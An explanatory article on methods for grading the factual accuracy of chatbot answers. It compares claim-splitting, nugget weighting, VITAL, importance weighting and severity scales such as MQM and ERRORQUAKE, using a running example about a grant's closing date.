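A grader can't mark a claim that someone is eligible without knowing that person's circumstances. Suppose a grant is open only to homeowners with a household income below £30,000. "You can get the grant" is true for a homeowner on £25,000 and false for a tenant on the same income.

Which? asked ChatGPT, "Do I need travel insurance?" ChatGPT answered that insurance was mandatory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area. That is a legal requirement only for people travelling on a visa, which UK residents don't need. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), a test of leading chatbots by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, found the same kind of error. Several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

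Splitting an answer into claims can make this worse by removing the condition. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from medical advice. The original advice was that if some tests were rare or uncommon, "they may recommend that you see a specialist" who knew them better. FActScore's splitter produced three claims: that the tests are rare, that they are uncommon, and that "they may recommend that you see a specialist". The first two present a possibility as fact, and the third omits the condition.

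A splitter could also drop the condition from "If your household income is below £30,000, you can apply for the grant", leaving "You can apply for the grant". An answer that never mentioned income would yield the same claim, so the metric would give the careful answer and the careless one the same mark. Huang and colleagues noticed that checkers tend to accept overly general claims like this because such claims resemble many passages in the source.

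Their method, MedScore, changes how answers are split into claims. Its prompt describes the common faults, gives eight worked examples and includes each sentence with its surrounding text. The model must write claims that make sense on their own and keep their conditions. The researchers compared MedScore with the splitters from FActScore and VeriScore on 300 medical answers, which a language model had adapted from doctors' replies on Reddit. They also labelled the claims from three of those answers by hand.

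| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims per answer | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Valid claims, three answers | 14 of 75 | 28 of 39 | 9 of 10 |
| Claims missing a condition or other detail, three answers | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Share of claims supported by medical literature | 45.3% | 63.0% | 65.2% |

VeriScore produced the cleanest claims, but it found nothing to check in 44 of the 300 answers. MedScore kept far more of the content but still lost some conditions. Three answers are too few to give reliable error rates. The bottom row is firmer evidence that the way answers are split matters, because the score varied by 20 points even with the same answers and checking method.

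Even with the condition intact, a wrong rule still gives some people the right decision. An answer that wrongly gives the income limit as £35,000 leads to the right decision for homeowners on £25,000 or £40,000 and the wrong one for those on £32,000. A grader could therefore test the rule on invented applicants, including several close to the limit, because a test with only very poor and very rich applicants would miss the error.

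### Exceptions left out

An answer can also mislead without containing a false claim. Suppose nobody can receive the grant twice. An answer that correctly gives the income limit and the homeowner rule but omits this exception has a factual precision of 100%. Someone who received the grant three years ago would still apply and be rejected.

An error is sometimes easier to spot when it is overstated. Copilot gave Which? the false answer that passengers are "always" entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. Without "always", a reader would probably understand the sentence the same way, but a checker might find a source that appears to support it.

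Claim checking can't catch a missing exception, a gap that Huang and colleagues acknowledge and leave to future work. A grader needs a reference answer that lists the exceptions a good answer should mention, and must check for each one. Full Fact wrote benchmark answers to its 22 questions and its staff assessed the responses by hand, so they could fault answers for omitting caveats as well as for false statements.

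No useful answer can mention every exception, so someone still has to decide which ones belong on the list. A reasonable test is whether the exception would change the decision of someone who could plausibly ask the question. The ban on second grants meets this test unless the asker has said that they have never applied.

### How well LLM judges catch wrong values

Tan and colleagues planted different types of error in answers about company finances. They then gave models the source document and measured how well the models found and labeled errors of each type. The table gives the models' F1 scores out of 100.

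| Model | Wrong number | Wrong date or period | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.5 | 24.6 | 19.8 |
| o3 | 52.2 | 83.8 | 63.8 |
| Phi-4, trained for the task | 86.0 | 93.3 | 92.1 |

o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, missed wrong numbers more often than wrong names, but it missed wrong dates least often. So the results don't support a general rule that judges miss wrong values more often than wrong names. Training helped a lot, but the test mistakes came from the same process as the training examples, and natural mistakes may be harder to catch.

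The scores probably also reflect confusion about labels. When the models only had to tell whether a text contained an error, o3 scored 90.3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 77.8. But GPT-4.1 mini also had trouble with the financial texts themselves. When asked to correct them, it left the share of supported statements at 40.1%, while o3 raised it to 91.0%. On texts based on Wikipedia, GPT-4.1 mini raised the share from 34.4% to 66.9%.

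Deciding whether a value is wrong is much harder without a source document. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* tested how well GPT-5.4 could find altered words in Japanese news articles using only its own knowledge. The model found 38.8% of the altered words, and 78.7% of the words it flagged had been altered, for an F1 of 52.0. On 147 errors that the newspaper had printed and corrected, its F1 was 16.9.

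The same study found that people and models get numbers wrong in different ways. Of the newspaper's 234 corrections, 15 changed the size of a number, such as 2 tons for 20,000 tons, and 11 changed a unit or period, such as "per barrel" for "per gallon". Of 620 false answers from language models, only one fell into either of these categories or a third, which covers Japanese characters that sound alike. The models' wrong numbers usually had as many digits as the right ones. More than half of the 620 came from a collection of deliberately induced errors, so the comparison isn't exact.

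This difference makes model errors harder to spot. GPT-5.4 was relatively good at finding wrong digits and units, probably because these errors often produce absurd values, such as a record human body weight of 635 grams. An incorrect closing date of 31 March would look plausible. *WirelessBench* shows that models do make unit errors when they have to calculate, but questions about deadlines or opening times seldom need a calculation.

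Judges also disagree with one another. Pall had two models, phi4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, assess the same 874 answers, and they agreed on 79.9%. The choice of method also changed the rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro came tenth of 12 models under string matching and first when phi4-mini judged the same answers.

### Answers that change from day to day

A correct grade may describe only the answer a chatbot gave that day. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. One of its five criteria was consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and when the question was reworded. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

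Most of the tests described so far report one answer per question, which can miss errors that appear only some of the time. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong closing date on one day in five. A test that asks once has an 80% chance of missing the error. Asking once on each of 11 days gives a 91% chance of catching it (1 − 0.8¹¹), assuming the days are independent. They may not be if an update to the model or a web page changes every later answer.

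Testing a chatbot only once is a bigger problem with a small test than with thousands of questions, where lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out. A chatbot with a one-in-five chance of error on each of 22 questions would get 4.4 wrong on average, but it could easily get three wrong one day and six the next. A difference of that size between two chatbots, each tested once, is weak evidence that one is better.

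Repeated tests also need a dated reference answer, since a chatbot should change its answer when the fact changes. Full Fact scores timeliness separately from consistency. It also scores factuality, because a chatbot that wrongly answers "31 March" every day is still consistent.

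## Weighting claims by their importance to the question

One alternative to weighting all claims equally is to weight each by its importance to answering the question. Researchers who tested question-answering systems began doing this in 2003, and several groups have since applied the idea to answers from LLMs. The best-developed version ranks Answer B, which gets the founding year and minister wrong, above Answer A, which gives too late a deadline. But it can't distinguish Answer A from Answer C, whose deadline is wrong in the harmless direction.

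### Vital and okay nuggets

*Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot test at NIST, the US standards agency. Research groups submitted eight sets of answers to 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?". For each question, an assessor read all the answers and listed the "nuggets", which are facts that an answer either contains or doesn't. The assessor marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that a good answer must include them. Later studies call the rest "okay". For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed six nuggets and marked three as vital: that he was an actor, his accident and his treatment.

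Recall counted only the vital nuggets. Precision was harder to measure, because assessors who tried to list every fact in an answer found the task unworkable. Voorhees used length as a rough substitute. Each nugget in an answer, vital or not, earned an allowance of 100 characters, and precision fell once the answer exceeded its total allowance:

Precision = 1 − (length − allowance) ÷ length

The final score treated recall as five times as important as precision.

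Nothing in this procedure checks for false statements, so a wrong founding year counts against an answer only by adding to its length. The effect of a wrong closing date depends on how the assessor words the nugget. If the nugget is "closes on 13 March", Answer A doesn't contain it and scores no better than an answer with no date. But some of the Reeve nuggets are only topics, such as "accident", and if the nugget were just "closing date", Answer A would get full credit for it.

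NIST adopted the method for TREC, its series of public tests for search and question-answering systems. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) found that the vital label made the scores unstable. For a question about the F-16 fighter, the only vital nugget was "First F16s built in 1974", so an answer without that date scored zero, whatever else it contained. In 2005, the median score was zero on 44 of the 75 questions.

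The judgments were also noisy. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* reports that 13 pairs of submissions happened to contain identical answers to this type of question. In one pair, assessors scored the same answers differently on 12 of the 64 questions.

### The pyramid method

Assessors often disagree about which facts are vital, and Lin and Demner-Fushman argue that no single assessor's opinion is the correct one. They borrowed a solution from the pyramid method, which weights each fact by the number of people who consider it important. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the method in 2004 for grading summaries. The few facts that nearly everyone picks sit at the top of the pyramid, above the many that only one person picks.

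For nuggets, Lin and Demner-Fushman asked several assessors to label the same list. A nugget's weight is the number of assessors who call it vital, divided by the highest number for any nugget in that question. If all ten assessors called the grant's closing date vital and two said the same of its founding year, the weights would be 1 and 0.2. Recall then becomes:

Recall = total weight of the nuggets in the answer ÷ total weight of all nuggets

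The researchers recruited nine assessors to add to NIST's original judgments and ranked the competing systems by each person's labels. The official ranking had an average Kendall correlation of 0.88 to 0.92 with the new assessors' rankings, depending on the year, where 1 means the same order. A ranking based on all ten people's labels had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94 with the individual rankings. Part of that gain is automatic, because the combined labels include each individual's own. Most of the benefit came from adding a second assessor, and the researchers found no significant improvement beyond two.

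Assessors can regard an attribute as vital even when nobody asks about it directly. The sample list for AARP, an American organisation for older people, contains nine nuggets, and one of the four vital ones is "Membership eligibility is 50+".

### Language models as assessors

Writing nuggets by hand took NIST's assessors about two and a half hours per question in 2024. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) automated the work with AutoNuggetizer, described in *The Great Nugget Recall*, and tested it on answers from systems that search for documents before writing. GPT-4o reads the relevant documents, lists up to 30 nuggets, and labels each as vital or okay. The system keeps the top 20, and GPT-4o then decides whether an answer supports each one fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports, so Answer A would get no credit for its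 closing date even if GPT-4o judged it partly right.

On 20 questions, human assessors wrote their own nuggets and labelled 59% of them vital, while GPT-4o labelled 70% of the nuggets it wrote for the same questions vital. Each extra vital nugget reduces the weight of the others, so labelling more of them vital brings the score closer to a plain count.

The automatic scores ranked whole systems much as human assessors did, with Kendall correlations of 0.89 when people edited GPT-4o's nuggets and 0.73 when they wrote their own. Agreement on single questions was much weaker, with averages between 0.36 and 0.54, and Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the method is inadequate to diagnose individual answers. Agreement improved when people chose the nuggets and GPT-4o only matched them to answers. On the questions with edited nuggets, for example, the single-question average rose from 0.49 to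 0.66. Someone testing a grants assistant could therefore get more reliable scores by having a person write the list of vital facts, which is a small job for a single scheme.

### How VITAL works

Nugget scores measure what an answer leaves out. In 2025, Wanner and colleagues applied the same labels to factual precision, in the study that falsified the key fact in thousands of answers and found that FActScore barely changed. Their alternative, a set of metrics called VITAL, adds a step between splitting an answer into claims and checking them. A language model reads the question, ranks the claims by importance, and labels each one "vital", "okay" or "less important". Only vital claims count toward the score.

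The ranking does not depend on whether a claim is true. The prompt tells the model to rank a false claim highly if it directly answers the question, and gives "Washington, D.C. is the capital of Canada" as an example of a vital claim. Without this instruction, a model that recognised a wrong closing date might rank it low for being wrong, and the score would not reflect the error.

Vital precision is then:

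Vital precision = supported vital claims ÷ all vital claims in the answer

The matching recall measure uses nuggets from AutoNuggetizer, so it doesn't depend on what the answer happens to mention:

Vital recall = vital nuggets in the answer ÷ all vital nuggets for the question

There are also two yes-or-no versions for a whole answer. One flags any answer with at least one unsupported vital claim, and the other flags any answer missing at least one vital nugget. Neither is a proportion, so adding true claims can't make the error count for less.

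### Testing VITAL on falsified answers

To test the metrics, Wanner and colleagues built VITALERRORS, a collection of 6,733 questions from six existing datasets. About 3,000 have a single answer, such as how many planets are in the solar system, and the rest are open-ended, such as requests for a biography.

GPT-4o wrote a paragraph in reply to each question, then produced two altered versions. The "missing" version leaves out the most important piece of information, and the "wrong" version falsifies it. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, the wrong version changes "Apache" to "Sioux". GPT-4o also did the splitting, ranking and checking. The table gives the average results as percentages.

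| Measure | Unaltered | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single-answer questions** | | | |
| FActScore | 82.58 | 82.75 | 76.63 |
| Vital precision | 72.81 | 72.22 | 48.73 |
| Answers flagged for an unsupported vital claim | 45.03 | 42.17 | 89.53 |
| Vital recall | 52.44 | 27.45 | 36.70 |
| **Open-ended questions** | | | |
| FActScore | 83.62 | 83.58 | 78.84 |
| Vital precision | 82.69 | 82.88 | 75.40 |
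| Answers flagged for an unsupported vital claim | 52.70 | 45.48 | 73.79 |
| Vital recall | 40.90 | 29.91 | 37.89 |

On single-answer questions, falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by 6 points and vital precision by 24. Most of this difference probably arises because vital precision averages over fewer claims. The unaltered answers contained about 22 claims on average, of which about 4.3 were vital, so one false claim would lower FActScore by about 4.5 points and vital precision by about 23. VITAL is more sensitive only if the model puts the false claim in the vital group.

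Precision and recall together help to distinguish a wrong value from a missing one. Removing the key fact cut vital recall by 25 points but left vital precision almost unchanged, while falsifying it lowered both. Recall alone would be misleading here because it was lower when the key fact was missing than when it was false, even though a false fact is usually more harmful.

The flag caught nearly 90% of the falsified answers to single-answer questions, but it also marked 45% of the unaltered ones. Some of these would have been mistakes by GPT-4o, and others true claims that the source documents didn't cover. The study doesn't report how many there were of each.

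A flag is weak evidence of a falsified key fact when such errors are rare. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers have a falsified key fact. At the measured rates, the flag would mark about 90 of those and about 405 of the other 900, so fewer than one in five flagged answers would have such an error. The flag could still help choose which answers a person should check, but that person would have to read about half of them.

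In unaltered answers to single-answer questions, support was lower for vital claims (73%) than for claims overall (83%). This fits the earlier worry that important claims may be wrong more often than trivial ones. Easy background claims, such as "X is a song", may explain part of the gap by raising the overall average.

### Labels that shift with the answer

A claim's label can change when the rest of the answer changes. One question in the collection is who wrote Whitney Houston's "I Wanna Dance with Somebody". In the unaltered answer, GPT-4o labelled the two claims naming the songwriters as vital and the 1987 release date as less important. In the version without the songwriters, it labelled no claim as vital but raised the release date to "okay".

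In the falsified version, it labelled four claims as vital, including the claim that the duo wrote the song specifically for Houston. It had labelled the equivalent claim in the unaltered answer "okay". The score therefore reflects changes in the labels as well as the planted error. Someone comparing several answers to one question could avoid this by fixing the list of vital attributes in advance, as nugget methods do.

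The errors in VITALERRORS also differ from those people meet in practical answers. In both the Geronimo and the Houston examples, the altered value is the name of a tribe or a person. These are attribute errors in the broad sense, but they aren't wrong dates, prices or eligibility rules, and the results aren't broken down by kind of value. The prompt also told GPT-4o that the change would most likely be in the first sentence, whereas a wrong closing date could just as easily be in the last line of an answer. In the falsified answers, the average FActScore over the opening claims was only about 60%, and it rose as later true claims diluted the error.

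Some falsified answers also contradict themselves. The Geronimo answer says that he belonged to the Sioux tribe and then places him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache. An automatic checker could therefore find both a false claim and a true one about his tribe.

### Why open-ended questions are harder

The gap between the two metrics almost disappears on open-ended questions, where falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by 5 points and vital precision by 7. Wanner and colleagues explain that such questions have no obvious key fact. It is unclear whether a person's birthplace matters more to a biography than their occupation, so the model labels many claims as vital. Unaltered answers to open-ended questions averaged about 11 vital claims, compared with about four for answers to single-answer questions.

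An answer with more vital claims is also more likely to have at least one that lacks support. If each claim had an independent 90% chance of support, the flag would mark 34% of answers with four vital claims and 69% of answers with 11. The recall flag is affected even more, because it depends on whether an answer covers the same material as the documents behind the nuggets. It marked 87% of unaltered open-ended answers and 89% of falsified ones, so it was almost useless for telling them apart.

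Practical questions can be either type. "When does the grant close?" has one answer, but the best answer to "Tell me about the grant" depends on whether the reader wants to apply, which the question doesn't specify. A tester can reduce the problem by stating the purpose in the question, as in "I want to apply for this grant. What do I need to know?"

### Graded weights

VITAL precision gives no weight to okay and less important claims. This is simple, but an answer could get every background fact wrong and still score 100%. An alternative is to count all the claims and give the important ones more weight.

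Wanner and colleagues tried weights that fall steadily with a claim's rank. In a simple version for 20 claims, the top claim gets a weight of 20, the next 19, and so on down to 1, for a total of 210. If Answer A's closing date ranked fourth, its weight would be 17, and the answer would score 92%. Answer B would score 99% if its two errors ranked last, but only 85% if they ranked fifth and sixth. Which answer scored higher would therefore depend on how the model ranked facts that are unimportant to the applicant. The researchers left these weights out of VITAL because they assume that every claim matters more than the one below it, which is rarely true. They consider it an open question where the weights should come from, and say the answer would have to reflect what users want and might vary with the type of question or topic.

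#### Weighting by how often models mention a fact

*MAD-Fact* (October 2025) adapts the pyramid method by replacing human assessors with three language models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model answers the question, and a program merges their claims into one reference list. A claim that all three models make gets a weight of 4, a claim that two make gets 3, and a claim that only one makes gets 2. Precision then becomes:

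Weighted precision = total weight of the supported claims ÷ total weight of all claims in the answer

Recall divides the same numerator by the total weight of the reference list. The researchers also tried a version in which covering 80% of that weight earns full recall, because the list tends to contain redundant facts.

They used the metric to compare nine models in English and Chinese. On the English questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest weighted precision, at 0.908, but came last overall because its recall was only 0.249. GPT-4 Turbo came first, with weighted precision of 0.877 and recall of 0.445. On the Chinese questions, QwQ-32B came first although it had the second-lowest precision. Recall mostly determined the order on both sets, so the results are only weak evidence of how well weighted precision detects a serious error.

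Two people also rated answers to 50 of the English questions, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.701 with the weighted F1 scores. That is encouraging, but the paper doesn't give the correlation for an unweighted score, so readers can't tell whether the weights helped.

It is also unclear how a false claim gets its weight. The reference list would contain "The grant closes on 13 March", assuming the three models got it right. Answer A's claim about 31 March covers the same attribute but has a different meaning. If the program matches claims by attribute, the error gets the full weight of 4. If it matches them by meaning, the false date isn't on the list and would probably get the lowest weight, so a wrong vital claim would count for less than a correct one.

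Frequency could also be a poor guide to what an applicant needs. If models all repeat a well-known scheme's history but disagree about this year's closing date, the history would get more weight. If all three gave last year's date, that date would get the highest weight on the reference list. The paper's example of a minor error is an outdated population figure for the Zhuang, China's largest ethnic minority, and its example of a major error is naming the wrong ethnic group. That ranking makes sense when the question is which group is the largest, but for a grant a number is often the part that matters.

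#### Rating relevance and salience

Jafari and colleagues (April 2026) ask a language model for the weights directly. Their system retrieves documents about the question and extracts a list of reference facts. An LLM judge then gives each fact two ratings from 1 to 5. Relevance is how directly the fact helps answer the question, and salience is how central it is to the topic. The system converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and adds them:

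Importance = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4

The constants α and β set the balance between the two, and the main version sets both to 1. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the reference facts. An answer covers a fact only if it states or clearly implies that fact, so an answer that gives "31 March" doesn't cover a reference fact that gives "13 March".

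Rating salience separately from relevance could be useful for practical questions. For example, the year a scheme was founded may be fairly salient to the scheme but irrelevant to applying for it. However, under the prompt, the judge rates salience by how important a sentence is "for answering the query", which is nearly the same as relevance, so in practice the two ratings may overlap more than their definitions suggest.

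The researchers tested six models on three sets of questions. With all facts weighted equally, the models covered between 30% and 44% of the reference facts on LongFact, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 3% to 11% on biographies. When the researchers varied the number of reference facts, the models covered a few highly important facts more reliably than the full list. Ranking by salience worked well for choosing the single most important fact, because models tend to mention the most prominent fact first. Relevance mattered more for longer lists.

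This system still doesn't weight precision, but unlike VeriScore, it separates claims the evidence contradicts from claims the evidence doesn't mention. Contradictions were most common in biographies, probably because of errors such as wrong birth years.

### Scoring the grant example

The table applies three of these methods to the grant answers. The calculation for the mention-based weights assumes that all three models mention the four vital facts, that only one mentions each background fact, and that a false claim takes the weight of the fact it replaces. The calculation for importance-weighted recall assumes 20 reference facts, with both ratings set at 5 for each vital fact and 2 for each background fact.

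| Answer | Plain precision | Vital precision | Vital-claim flag | Mention-weighted precision | Importance-weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: closing date too late | 95% | 75% | Yes | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| B: wrong founding year and minister | 90% | 100% | No | 91.7% | 93.8% |
| C: closing date too early | 95% | 75% | Yes | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| A with 20 more true background claims | 97.5% | 75% | Yes | 95.5% | 87.5% |
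| A with the closing date left out | 100% | 100% | No | 100% | 87.5% |

Answers A and C score 3 out of 4 on vital precision and Answer B gets full marks, which reverses the order under plain precision. Padding no longer helps Answer A. But leaving out the closing date raises vital precision to 100%, so a tester would also need to report vital recall, which would be 75%.

Mention-weighted precision gives all three original answers the same score, because two errors with a weight of 2 lower the score as much as one with a weight of 4. Changing the weights would break the tie, but there is no obvious reason to count a closing date twice as much as a minister's name rather than ten times as much. If the program matched false claims by meaning and gave them a weight of 1, Answer A would score 97.8% and Answer B 95.7%, which is the wrong order for an applicant.

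Answer B scores higher than Answer A on importance-weighted recall, but combining that recall with unweighted precision nearly eliminates the difference. The resulting F1 scores are 0.911 for Answer A and 0.918 for Answer B.

Splitting can still affect vital precision. If the program split the closing-date sentence into "The grant has a closing date" and "The closing date is 31 March", and the model labelled both as vital, Answer A would score 4 out of 5 instead of 3 out of 4, although the flag would stay the same.

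### Importance and consequence

None of the importance methods separates Answer A from Answer C. In VITAL, this is because the model is told to rank claims regardless of truth. "The grant closes on 31 March" and "The grant closes on 6 March" answer the same part of the question, so they get the same label. The consequence of an error depends on the true value, the value given and what the reader does next, none of which affects the label.

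Importance and consequence can also differ when the question changes:

| Question | Error in the answer | Importance | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must I apply? | 31 March instead of 13 March | Vital | The reader misses the grant |
| When must I apply? | 6 March instead of 13 March | Vital | The reader hurries |
| How much does the grant pay? | Right amount, but adds that it closes on 31 March | Okay or less important | The reader may miss the grant |
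| When did the scheme begin? | Wrong founding year | Vital | Usually none |

The third row is the most troubling for a tester. The reader asked only about the amount, so an answer could score 100% on vital precision while including a false deadline.

A tester could deal with the third row by asking the model which claims a reader might act on instead of which claims answer the question. The closing date would then count as vital whenever it appeared, and the founding year rarely would. As far as the studies above show, no one has published a test of this on practical questions, and the model would have to predict what readers do with an answer. The first two rows would still tie, because a reader might act on either date. To separate them, a grader has to compare the given date with the true one and estimate how much harm the difference would do, as expected-loss scoring does.

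## Severity scales for factual errors

Unlike importance labels, a severity scale can separate Answer A from Answer C, because the grader compares the wrong value with the right one and decides how bad the mistake is. But studies differ on what makes an error bad. In translation, severity usually depends on how far the error distorts the text, and in the main study of AI answers to general questions, it depends mostly on how false the answer is. Medical researchers more often grade the harm an error could do to a patient.

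### How a scale works

A severity scale has levels, such as minor, major and critical. Each level has an anchor, which is a definition or example showing when to use it. Raters, who may be people or LLM judges, assign a level to each error or to the whole answer.

The last step is to combine the grades into one figure. The simplest rule gives each severity level a penalty and adds the penalties up. Under this rule, several minor errors can count as much as a serious one. If the penalty is five points for a wrong deadline that makes someone miss a grant and one point for a trivial slip, five trivial slips are as bad as the wrong deadline. Other rules avoid this by failing any answer that contains a critical error, or by reporting the number of errors at each level.

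### Fixed penalties in machine translation

The best-known scale of this kind belongs to Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for judging translations that began in an EU-funded project in 2014. A reviewer compares a translation with the original text, marks each error, and records its type and severity. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe four levels and their default penalties:

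| Level | When to use it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or a fault that isn't the translator's | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how usable, clear or reliable the text is | 1 |
| Major | Serious effect on any of these | 5 |
| Critical | The whole text is unfit for its purpose, or the error risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 |

An organisation can also weight some types of error more heavily than others. If all types count equally, the raw score is:

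Raw score = 100 × (1 − total penalty ÷ number of words)

Good translations all score close to 100 on this scale, so Lommel and colleagues also describe a calibrated score, which moves the pass mark to a more convenient number. In their example, a text passes if it has no more than 10 penalty points per 1,000 words, which is a raw score of at least 99. If the calibrated pass mark is 90, the calibrated score is 100 minus the penalty points per 1,000 words.

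Suppose a grader applies MQM to the grant example, treating the scheme's official page as the original text, and each answer is 400 words long. Answer A's closing date could cost an applicant £2,000, so the grader rates it critical. The grader rates a missing closing date as major, and rates the early date in Answer C and both errors in Answer B as minor.

| Answer | Penalty | Raw score | Calibrated score |
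|---|---|---|---|
| A: closing date too late | 25 | 93.75 | 37.5 |
| B: wrong founding year and minister | 2 | 99.5 | 95 |
| C: closing date too early | 1 | 99.75 | 97.5 |
| A padded to 800 words | 25 | 96.9 | 68.8 |
| A with the closing date left out | 5 | 98.75 | 87.5 |

Answers A and C now have very different scores, and only Answers B and C pass. Leaving out the date no longer earns a perfect score, because MQM counts omissions as errors. Longer answers still lose less for the same error, so Answer A would pass if it ran to 2,500 words. Many organisations prevent this by failing any text with a critical error.

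Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations whose scoring formula didn't match its evaluators' judgment on longer texts, even for major errors. The evaluators would fail a one-page text for a single major mistranslation. For a seven-page text, the formula allowed seven major mistranslations, but the evaluators wanted to fail the text at three or four.

Answer A's result depends on the grader calling its date critical. A grader who called both wrong closing dates major would give A and C the same raw score, 98.75. The right severity level also depends on what the text is for. *Preliminary Stage*, part of an MQM tutorial, points out that an error can be critical in one translation project and minor in another.

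The penalties are a convention too. Lommel and colleagues ask only that they rise exponentially from one level to the next. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) uses 50, 150 and 1,500 for minor, major and critical errors, so a major error counts as much as three minor ones, compared with five under MQM's defaults. A text with four minor errors therefore scores better than a text with one major error under MQM's defaults, but worse under the Parliament's penalties. The Parliament is also much harsher on short texts. In a sample of up to 1,500 characters, one critical error lowers the mark from 100 to 0 if the error's type has a weight of 1.

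### How translation researchers use severity now

WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, has mostly moved to a simpler scheme called Error Span Annotation, in which annotators mark each error as minor or major and then choose the overall score themselves. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators used MQM for only two language pairs and Error Span Annotation for the others. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors in WMT's 2026 evaluation, 49.1% of them graded major. None of these errors is labelled by type, whereas most taxonomies of factual errors record type but not severity.

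The automatic part of the competition still uses fixed penalties. WMT (2026) has programs find and grade the errors in a translation, then converts their marks into a score by subtracting 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. A program that finds an error but gives it the wrong grade gets partial credit.

Neither scheme has a critical level. According to *REBEAL* (2026), even when WMT's annotators used MQM, the standard scoring treated critical errors as major and reserved the 25-point penalty for text that wasn't a translation. Some researchers still use the original penalties of 1, 5 and 25, as *LQM* (2026) does.

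WMT's definitions would also undo the result for the grant example. They describe minor errors as imperfections that don't affect the core message, such as awkward phrasing, and give "incorrect information" as an example of a major error. Read literally, these definitions make all four errors in the grant answers major. Answers A and C would then score 90 and Answer B would score 80, the same order that plain claim counting gives.

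Finer scales have the same limitation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses a four-point scale, based on WMT's guidelines, from a slight change of wording to a substantial distortion. On the five-point scale in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), the bottom level is for errors that some translators wouldn't consider mistakes, and the top two are mainly for errors that significantly distort the meaning. These levels suit translation, where the reviewer often has no particular reader in mind. But they would give the same grade to an equally distorted founding year and closing date, even though only the wrong closing date is likely to cost the reader money.

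### ERRORQUAKE: severity in AI answers

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, June 2026) applied a severity scale to AI answers. The study tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 10,000 questions written by a language model. The questions cover eight subjects, including law, history and finance, at five levels of difficulty. The hardest include trap questions designed to get a model to invent things.

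Each answer gets a grade from 0 to 4 in steps of a half:

| Grade | Label | Anchor or example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | Accurate and complete |
| 0.5 | Trivial imprecision | A date off by one in a direction that doesn't matter |
| 1 | Minor imprecision | A wrong middle name |
| 1.5 | Moderate imprecision | Someone acting on it might reach a modestly wrong conclusion |
| 2 | Moderate error | The wrong year for a major event |
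| 2.5 | Substantial error | Several wrong claims, or one that is central to the question |
| 3 | Major error | An answer built around a wrong claim, such as the wrong law |
| 3.5 | Minor fabrication | Invented information confined to one part of the answer |
| 4 | Major fabrication | An invented statute, book or court case |

Two LLM judges graded each answer, and no model graded its own answers. If the two grades were within one point, Wang averaged them. Otherwise, a third judge graded the answer and Wang took the median.

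#### The slope b

Wang wanted a single number for how quickly errors become rarer as they become more severe, and borrowed one from the study of earthquakes. Small earthquakes are common and large ones rare, and the Gutenberg–Richter law describes how fast the numbers fall:

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

Here N is the number of errors graded m or higher, a reflects how many errors there are overall, and b is the slope. Each extra point of severity divides N by 10 to the power b, so a lower b means a larger share of the errors are severe.

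The paper's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both got 58.6% of the questions wrong but have b values of 0.655 and 1.122, respectively. At those slopes, each extra point of severity would divide the number of errors by about 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral. If both started with 1,000 errors graded 1 or higher, DeepSeek would have about 49 graded 3 or higher and Ministral about 6.

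The paper's own counts don't show this difference. They give the number of errors to expect per million questions:

| Grade | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or higher | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2 or higher | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 or higher | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3 or higher | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 or higher | 501 | 752 |

The two models made major errors at the same rate, but Ministral made more errors at the other four thresholds. The figures come from about 4,000 questions, so the row for grade 3 represents only about 17 answers from each model.

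The slopes are misleading because they cover different ranges of severity. Wang estimated b with this formula:

b = 0.434 ÷ (average grade − cut-off + 0.25)

The average includes only errors at or above the cut-off, which a program chose separately for each model. In the full results, the cut-off is 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral, so DeepSeek's slope describes all its errors, while Ministral's describes only the worst 4%. With a cut-off of 0.5, Ministral's b falls to 0.534, lower than DeepSeek's.

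The wider claim, that models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are, has better support. Wang looked for pairs of models with error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes. Of 210 possible pairs, 31 qualified on the LLM judges' grades and 85 on what the paper calls human-consensus grades. When every model had the same cut-off, the judges' grades still gave 22 to 38 pairs at cut-offs from 1.5 to 2.5, but only two at a cut-off of 3. A simpler test, which ignored b and compared how many errors were graded 3 or higher, found 58 pairs.

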